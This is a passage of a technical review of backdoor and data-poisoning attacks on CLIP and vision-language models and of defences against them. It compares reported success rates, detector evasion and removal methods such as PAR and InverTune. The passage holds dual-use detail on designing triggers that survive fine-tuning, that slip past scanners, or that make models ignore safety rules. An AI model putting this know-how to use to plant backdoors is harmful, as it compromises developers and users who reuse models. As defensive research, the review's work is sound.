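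The driving results are the weakest. The detectors estimate the position and size of vehicles in three dimensions from a single camera, and the trigger produced a false car about one time in nine. The infected models were also less accurate, with average precision on KITTI's easy cases falling from 15.56 to 12.93 for one detector and from 24.10 to 19.10 for the other. Liu and colleagues say the results demonstrate the attack's effectiveness and suggest that it could work from stickers on walls or road signs. At these rates, the attack looks more like a proof of concept than a practical threat to cars.

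### When the developer trains the backbone too

In the main experiments, the developer freezes the infected backbone. As with a linear probe, this is the best case for the attacker. When Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the backbone on clean detection data, attack success fell from 88.20% to below 20% after six epochs, or passes through the data.

They fine-tuned only the last one, two or three stages of the five-stage network. The first two stages always stayed frozen, which they describe as common when developers adapt a model. These early stages compute the simple features that the textured trigger depends on, so preserving those features is evidently not enough to preserve the backdoor. Fine-tuning also improved the detector's performance on clean pictures, which gives developers a reason to do it even if they don't suspect a backdoor.

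The backdoor is a serious threat to developers who freeze the backbone, but a much smaller one to those who train most of it. Liu and colleagues note that a success rate of 10% to 20% after fine-tuning is still better than most older attacks achieve without fine-tuning. That comparison between attacks is fair, but it doesn't change the risk to developers.

### Tests with three detection methods

Liu and colleagues also tested whether existing tools would find the backdoor in the ResNet-50 classifier before anyone built a detector on it. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that makes the model assign pictures to that class. It flags the model as backdoored if one class's pattern is an outlier, with a score above 2. The model with Pre-trained Trojan scored 1.927, compared with 2.152 for a BadNets model and 1.638 for a clean one. AEVA looks for similar outliers using only the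 model's responses to queries, with a threshold of 4. Pre-trained Trojan scored −0.653, very close to the clean model's −0.651, while BadNets scored 4.568.

AEVA clearly failed to detect the backdoor. Neural Cleanse came much closer to detecting it, and one model of each kind is too little evidence to conclude that the attack reliably evades Neural Cleanse.

TeCo examines incoming pictures instead of the model. It distorts each picture in several ways and checks whether the label changes at similar strengths of distortion. Liu and colleagues scored how well TeCo separates pictures with the trigger from clean ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.76 against Pre-trained Trojan and 0.93 against BadNets, so it could still partly detect Pre-trained Trojan. But TeCo works only for classification, so the developer of an object detector couldn't use it on the finished detector.

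### Models that answer questions about images

A chat model that accepts pictures usually combines an image encoder, often CLIP's, with a language model and a module that connects them. In a step called instruction tuning, developers then train it on examples that each contain a picture, an instruction and a good answer, often with the image encoder frozen. Freezing helps the Pre-trained Trojan attack, whose backdoor is already in the encoder, but hinders an attacker who can only poison the instruction data, because a clean, frozen encoder can't learn to respond to a new patch.

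Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), again including Aishan Liu, try to get around this in *VL-Trojan*. The attacker can add a few examples to the instruction data and knows the image encoder's weights, but cannot access the rest of the model or control its training. An ordinary patch barely changes the frozen encoder's embedding of a picture, so the poisoned data pairs almost the same input with two different answers. The attacker therefore uses the encoder to design the patch in advance, so that the embeddings of patched pictures are close together and far from those of clean pictures. The trainable module can then learn to treat patched pictures as a separate group. The full attack also adds a short string of characters to the question as a second trigger.

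In the main experiment, the team poisoned 116 picture-description examples, 0.5% of the set, so that the answers mentioned a banana. They used the set to tune the smallest version of OpenFlamingo, an open model, and tested it on COCO photographs. The attack succeeded 99.82% of the time, compared with 37.30% for BadNets, the best older attack tested. In a test with half as much poison and no text trigger, distancing the poisoned pictures from clean ones mattered most. A patch designed only to do this succeeded 88.96% of the time, compared with 16.64% for one designed only to bunch the poisoned pictures together and 96.68% for one designed to do both.

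The attack's reported lead over older methods is 62.52 percentage points in the preprint but only 15.68 points in the journal version by Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025).

The patch also depends on the attacker knowing which encoder the model uses. When the team designed it on three other versions of CLIP, the image trigger alone succeeded 0.68%, 1.10% and 64.62% of the time. Adding the text trigger raised all three rates above 97%, but the attacker must then also get the characters into the user's question. For OpenFlamingo, at least, it is realistic to assume the attacker knows the encoder, because OpenFlamingo uses a public CLIP model.

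### When training and test data differ

An attacker who poisons instruction data doesn't know what pictures and questions users will later supply. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this matters. Liu is one of the corresponding authors. The researchers used an image generator to redraw the training pictures in an Expressionist or a Realist style, and language models to shorten or expand the questions and answers. They then poisoned 5% of the altered data, tuned OpenFlamingo on it and tested the model on ordinary photographs.

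Changing the style of the training pictures weakened the attacks most. On COCO, the BadNets patch succeeded 7.68% of the time after training on Expressionist pictures and 14.32% after Realist ones, while Blended still succeeded 99.20% and 98.42% of the time. Liang and colleagues conclude that a trigger carries over best if it is distinctive and doesn't depend on a particular model or type of picture. The BadNets patch worked again when as little as a tenth of the training data was in the original style, so its failure may be uncommon in practice, where instruction data usually comes from many sources.

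From these findings they built an attack called MABA, which places a yellow oval on the parts of a picture that matter most to the correct answer. They measured the share of an attack's success that survives the change of style, and report averages over three models and two styles of 0.318 for BadNets and 0.682 for MABA. The six scores they list for each attack instead average 0.27 and 0.61, a similar gain. Blended, a much older and simpler attack, scored 0.986, although its pattern covers the whole picture and is harder to hide. MABA did poorly on one of the three models, Blip-2, where it kept only about a quarter of its success. They don't examine defences in any depth.

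### Results on newer open models

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark by researchers at Fudan University and two other universities, includes both VL-Trojan and a version of MABA with image and text triggers. It tests them on two open 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, at a poisoning rate of about 1%. Both attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time at making the models refuse to answer, add the attacker's text to an answer, ignore safety rules or describe a different picture. They were less successful at making the models name the wrong object, the task closest to the banana tests in the original papers. On this task, VL-Trojan succeeded 68.3% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 55.9% on Qwen2.5-VL, while MABA succeeded 62.5% and 50.1% of the time, respectively.

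The text trigger accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. When VL-Trojan was meant to produce a refusal, the text trigger alone worked every time on both models, while the image trigger alone never worked.

Image triggers can still work on these models without any text. With 1% poisoning, the BadNets patch never made LLaVA-1.5 refuse, but with 5% it did so 99.3% of the time. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that BadNets, Blended and a third image trigger succeeded 100% of the time on the newer Qwen3-VL, in all four sizes tested, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. The paper's defence, which adjusts the model's attention while it answers, reduced all twelve success rates to 0% and lowered question-answering scores by at most 2.6 points. The Qwen3-VL tests did not include VL-Trojan or MABA.

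## Removing and detecting the backdoors, and what this means for reused models

BadCLIP tests its attack only against defences that already existed. Other researchers have since built new defences and tested them against BadCLIP, among other attacks, and the best of these defences nearly eliminates it. The results below all concern the image-patch attack by Liang, Zhu and colleagues, except where the text specifies the prompt-learning attack of the same name.

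### Pushing the model away from its poisoned state

Singh and colleagues argue that CleanCLIP works best on triggers that resemble the image distortions it uses, which probably include random noise but not stripes. When they gave CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss more weight, clean accuracy fell but a striped trigger worked about as often as before. Their alternative, PAR (Perturb and Recover), assumes nothing about the trigger. It fine-tunes the suspect model while pushing its embeddings away from their original values, in the hope that a large enough change will break the link between trigger and target.

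Let *I<sub>j</sub>* be the current embedding of the *j*-th picture in a batch of *N*, and *I<sub>j</sub>*<sup>0</sup> the embedding that the suspect model gave it before cleaning. The average squared distance between them is

$$S_I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert I_j-I_j^0\rVert^2=2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\langle I_j,I_j^0\rangle$$

*S<sub>T</sub>* is the same quantity for the captions. PAR minimises

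$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}-\tfrac{1}{2}(S_I+S_T)$$

and ignores either distance while it is above a threshold. The first term is CLIP's usual loss. Singh and colleagues set the threshold at 2.15. At that distance the average cosine between old and new embeddings is −0.075, so the new ones are roughly at right angles to the old.

This need not damage the model, because CLIP only compares pictures with captions, and both sets of embeddings can move together without changing any score. For the same reason, the formula can't guarantee that PAR will remove a backdoor. Rotating both sets in the same way would satisfy the formula but leave every patched picture as close to the banana captions as before, so whether PAR works has to be tested experimentally.

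PAR used 250,000 clean image-caption pairs to cut attack success on the BadCLIP team's poisoned ResNet-50 model from 98.8% to 30.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.6% to 53.4%. CleanCLIP left attack success about ten points higher in the same test. The gap was wider in caption retrieval for COCO photographs, where a banana caption ranked in the top five for 31.2% of patched pictures after PAR and 62.6% after CleanCLIP. The simple striped patch was harder to remove than BadCLIP's optimised one, and still worked 42.4% of the time after PAR.

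A defender without a trusted dataset could use synthetic images. On a ViT-B/32 model with the striped trigger, 250,000 synthetic pairs cut attack success to 15.9%, compared with 50.1% for real pairs, but clean accuracy was 50.0% instead of 54.4%. Singh and colleagues did not test this on BadCLIP.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who knew the trigger could target the repair more precisely. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a working substitute for the trigger and uses it to find the affected parts of the network.

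They start by looking for the attacker's target. They compute one faint pattern that makes the model misclassify pictures in general, then compare how often the model predicts each label with and without it. In a backdoored model, the errors concentrate on the target label, apparently because the backdoor makes it easier to push pictures toward that label. When the target was "mushroom", that label's share of the predictions rose by about 97 percentage points. The only other noticeable rise was 2 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom.

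Next they search for a small pattern that pushes pictures towards the suspected target while changing the pictures and their embeddings as little as possible. It doesn't have to look like the real trigger. Against BadCLIP, the reconstructed pattern worked on 89.72% of pictures.

Finally, they compare the network's internal activations with and without this pattern. They find the layers and groups of neurons that react most, and fine-tune only those neurons until they respond the same way to both versions of a picture. A second loss term keeps the scores between clean pictures and captions near their previous values. Without that term, clean accuracy fell to 0.12%.

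InverTune reduced BadCLIP's success rate from 98.36% to 0.49% on a ResNet-50 model that Sun and colleagues had poisoned themselves. Clean accuracy fell from 58.32% to 55.25%. The method used 50,000 clean ImageNet pictures, though the final tuning step needed only 64. When they tuned the model with the faint pattern from the first step instead of the reconstructed trigger, the attack still succeeded 54.33% of the time.

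The result held for three other targets, including "banana", and for three other image encoders, with attack success never above 1.51%. The loss in accuracy was less consistent, at about one point for "banana" on ResNet-50 but seven on ViT-B/16. The method also has to compare predictions over a list of labels, so it might miss a target the defender didn't think to include.

In Sun and colleagues' plots of the embeddings, patched pictures formed their own cluster and did not mix with pictures of the target class. The BadCLIP team wanted the two to be similar, so that training on pictures of real bananas would leave the backdoor intact. If the two are in fact separate, a defender can change one without much disturbing the other, which fits InverTune's results.

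### Conflicting results for CleanerCLIP

CleanerCLIP builds on CleanCLIP by fine-tuning with captions whose meaning has been deliberately altered in small ways. Siyuan Liang, BadCLIP's first author, also co-authored CleanerCLIP. In their 2026 paper on BadCLIP++, Liang and colleagues report that CleanerCLIP cut the original BadCLIP's success rate to 1.61%, with clean accuracy at 52.95%.

Sun and colleagues found the same defence much less effective, with 16% to 25% of attacks still succeeding across four targets. The two papers' results also differ on which attack is harder to remove. In the BadCLIP++ tests, attacks using a patch of random noise still succeeded 38.77% of the time after CleanerCLIP, far more often than BadCLIP. Sun and colleagues found the reverse, with the noise patch succeeding only 3.87% of the time. Until someone explains the difference, the 1.61% figure seems too optimistic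 to rely on.

The table compares the results on ResNet-50, in per cent. The target was "mushroom" in Sun and colleagues' tests and "banana" in the others.

| Defence | Tested by | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | Singh and colleagues | 98.8 → 30.4 | 58.6 → 53.4 |
| PAR | Sun and colleagues | 98.36 → 17.78 | 58.32 → 50.95 |
| CleanerCLIP | Liang and colleagues | 98.81 → 1.61 | 58.60 → 52.95 |
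| CleanerCLIP | Sun and colleagues | 98.36 → 21.16 | 58.32 → 51.74 |
| InverTune | Sun and colleagues | 98.36 → 0.49 | 58.32 → 55.25 |

BadCLIP did not withstand these methods, at least on this encoder. But a trigger that works one time in five is still useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. PAR and CleanerCLIP are also unreliable on other encoders. On ViT-B/32, Sun and colleagues found that BadCLIP still succeeded 76.37% of the time after PAR and 64.60% after CleanerCLIP, whereas Singh and colleagues had measured 18.2% after PAR on the same architecture. Only InverTune's designers have reported its near-zero results, so it also needs independent testing.

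### The attackers' reply

BadCLIP++ is a new attack designed to be harder to detect and to survive more retraining. Of the six BadCLIP authors, only Siyuan Liang and Ee-Chien Chang worked on it. At the same 0.3% poisoning rate, Liang and colleagues report a success rate of at least 99.98% after plain fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and a third method called TSC, and 96.32% after CleanerCLIP. The CleanerCLIP result contradicts the abstract, which gives a success rate above 99.90% under all nineteen defences tested.

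They also give a proof that clean training won't weaken the backdoor, with much the same limits as the theorem in BadCLIP's supplement.

The more serious gap is that the nineteen defences include neither PAR nor InverTune. BadCLIP++ may well be much more persistent than BadCLIP, but its designers haven't tested it against the method that did best against BadCLIP. The defence papers discussed here don't test BadCLIP++ either, so these figures come only from the team that built it.

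### Screening the training data

Whoever trains the model can also find the poisoned pictures and remove them. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, does this with ordinary outlier detection.

The defender first trains a CLIP model on the suspect data, then embeds the pictures and looks at how crowded each one's neighbourhood is. Poisoned pictures share a trigger, so they gather in a region away from everything else. At a low poisoning rate, a random batch contains very few of them, and each has to look a long way for its nearest neighbours. Let *d<sub>k</sub>*(*q*) be the distance from embedding *q* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. One of the scores is

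$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where *N<sub>k</sub>*(*q*) is the set of *q*'s *k* nearest neighbours. If *q* is 0.9 from its sixteenth neighbour, and each of its neighbours is 0.6 from its own, the score is 1.5. A picture in an evenly crowded region scores about 1.

With a patch trigger at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, this score ranked a random poisoned picture above a random clean one 99.86% of the time. The researchers then used a related score to remove the most suspicious 10% of the data and trained a new model on the rest. Attack success fell from 100% to zero, and clean accuracy from 17.0% to 16.2%. Screening took 15 minutes on four graphics processors, but that excludes training the first model and retraining, which takes as much computation again.

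The study did not include BadCLIP. BadCLIP's higher poisoning rate alone shouldn't be an obstacle. At 0.3%, a batch of 2,048 contains about six poisoned pictures, so the sixteenth neighbour is still likely to be clean. The separate cluster that Sun and colleagues saw also suggests that screening could work. But BadCLIP's poisoned pictures carry varied, realistic captions and a patch designed to imitate the target, so a direct test is needed to be sure. Someone who has only the finished weights can't use the method.

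The same study found what looks like a backdoor that nobody planted. CC3M, a widely used set of web pictures and captions, contains 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption. From a public OpenCLIP model trained on a related dataset, the researchers recovered a cake-like pattern that made the model match 98.92% of ImageNet pictures to that caption. Two searches for a shark pattern on their own model reached only 45.37% and 13.09%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the cake search started from a picture of a cake and the shark search from random values. Still, the result suggests that an official model can contain a backdoor without an attacker's involvement.

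### Which uses of a poisoned CLIP are at risk

CLIP's two encoders are often used in different products. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) reproduced five attacks, including both named BadCLIP, and tested each poisoned model in several kinds of system. They used a ViT-B/32 encoder and mostly CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

The image-patch BadCLIP succeeded 99.94% of the time in zero-shot classification and 99.92% in a classifier trained on frozen image features. To locate the backdoor, Xiang and colleagues combined encoders from the poisoned model and a clean one. The attack succeeded 99.93% of the time with the poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder, but only 9.94% with the reverse combination, which is about chance for ten classes. So the backdoor is in the image encoder, even though the attack trains both encoders, and any product that reuses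 that image encoder can inherit it.

In image-text retrieval, however, they report a success rate of only 0.01%. This is hard to reconcile with the other tests. Singh and colleagues found banana captions among the top five for 99.8% of patched COCO pictures before cleaning, and Sun and colleagues found the target among the top ten for 99.28%. Zero-shot classification is a search for the nearest caption, so a patch that works there should also work when the system retrieves captions for a patched picture.

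The results most likely differ because the tests measure different things. Singh and colleagues and Sun and colleagues use a patched picture to search for captions. Xiang and colleagues interpret their result as showing that the backdoor doesn't transfer to searches that start from text, where the query can't contain a patch. Their additional COCO test certainly starts from text, since its trigger is a nonsense word in the query, which an image-patch backdoor was never trained to respond to. The 0.01% result is therefore no reason to think that retrieval is safe when users supply the pictures.

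The audit also found that older attacks carried over to frozen features, with success rates of 99.96% for BadEncoder and 100% for an attack like Carlini and Terzis's. In the original BadCLIP comparison, none of the older attacks reached 0.2% with a linear probe. That comparison used ResNet-50 and ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The audit used a different encoder and different images, and it chose its target from the ten classes that the final classifier had to recognise, which favours the attacker.

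Results in the BadCLIP++ paper also vary a great deal between downstream datasets. The random-noise attack on ResNet-50 succeeded 0.19% of the time in a linear probe on ImageNet and 23.39% of the time in one on CIFAR-10. BadCLIP's success rate fell from 76.00% on ImageNet to 8.06% on CIFAR-10, which is below chance for ten classes. The target may have changed along with the dataset, because the tests used "banana" and "dog" as targets, and CIFAR-10 includes dogs but not bananas. Neither developers nor attackers can assume they know whether a backdoor will survive in a new classifier.

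Xiang and colleagues also built a backdoor that affects only the text encoder. Adding its trigger to a search query raised the target's chance of coming first in COCO retrieval by 52.5 percentage points, while products that used only the image encoder were almost unaffected. A scan of the image encoder, such as DECREE's, would not detect this backdoor.

### What someone who downloads a model can do

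The easiest precaution is to download weights from the original publisher and compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one the publisher lists. This stops an attacker who uploads an altered copy to a look-alike page, the main route for BadCLIP and for the re-release version of Pre-trained Trojan. It doesn't protect against a model that was already poisoned when the publisher released it, so the OpenCLIP model with the birthday-cake pattern would pass the check.

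In the ethical statement of the Pre-trained Trojan paper, Liu and colleagues similarly describe official downloads as a barrier to their attack, and say that full fine-tuning removes the backdoor. This advice is useful because developers can follow it without knowing who planted the backdoor or when. But in their own experiment, fine-tuning with part of the backbone frozen only weakened the backdoor. Training CLIP's whole image encoder nearly eliminated older attacks in Bansal and colleagues' tests, but nobody in the work discussed here has tried this on BadCLIP. A developer who has the computing resources for full fine-tuning should still do it, but shouldn't treat it as proof that the backdoor is gone.

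Full fine-tuning for one task is less suitable for someone who wants CLIP's zero-shot abilities, which depend on the match between its two encoders. For that user, InverTune has the best results so far and needs the least clean data, while PAR is simpler and doesn't depend on guessing the target. Either is likely to lower accuracy by a few points, even if the model was already clean.

Scanning is worth doing before any of this, mainly because a positive result is useful. DECREE catches many older backdoors but missed BadCLIP, so a model that passes may still contain a backdoor planted by a careful attacker. The first step of InverTune could serve as a second scan, since errors suddenly concentrating on one label are a reason to reject the model. However, Sun and colleagues present this step as part of a repair and don't report how often it would wrongly flag clean models.

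Someone who reaches CLIP only through another company's service can't retrain it, so they have to filter the pictures instead. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, mask one part of a picture at a time and measure how far the embedding moves. If a small region has an unusually large effect, their filter, CLIPGuard, paints over it with plausible background. This needs no clean data and could in principle stop a visible patch from triggering a backdoor, however the backdoor got into the model. It takes about a second per ImageNet picture at the recommended setting. It would suit a trigger spread over the whole image less naturally, although they report good results there too.

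Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that CLIPGuard cut BadCLIP's success rate from 98.80% to 2.13%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.60% to 55.34%. The evidence is weak. Their figures for the undefended model and for PAR match those Singh and colleagues published for ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet, yet they say they tested ViT-B/16 on a ten-class subset. The PAR and CleanerCLIP success rates are also identical to two decimal places on two datasets. A filter is a reasonable extra layer for a service that accepts pictures from strangers, but these numbers don't justify relying on one alone.
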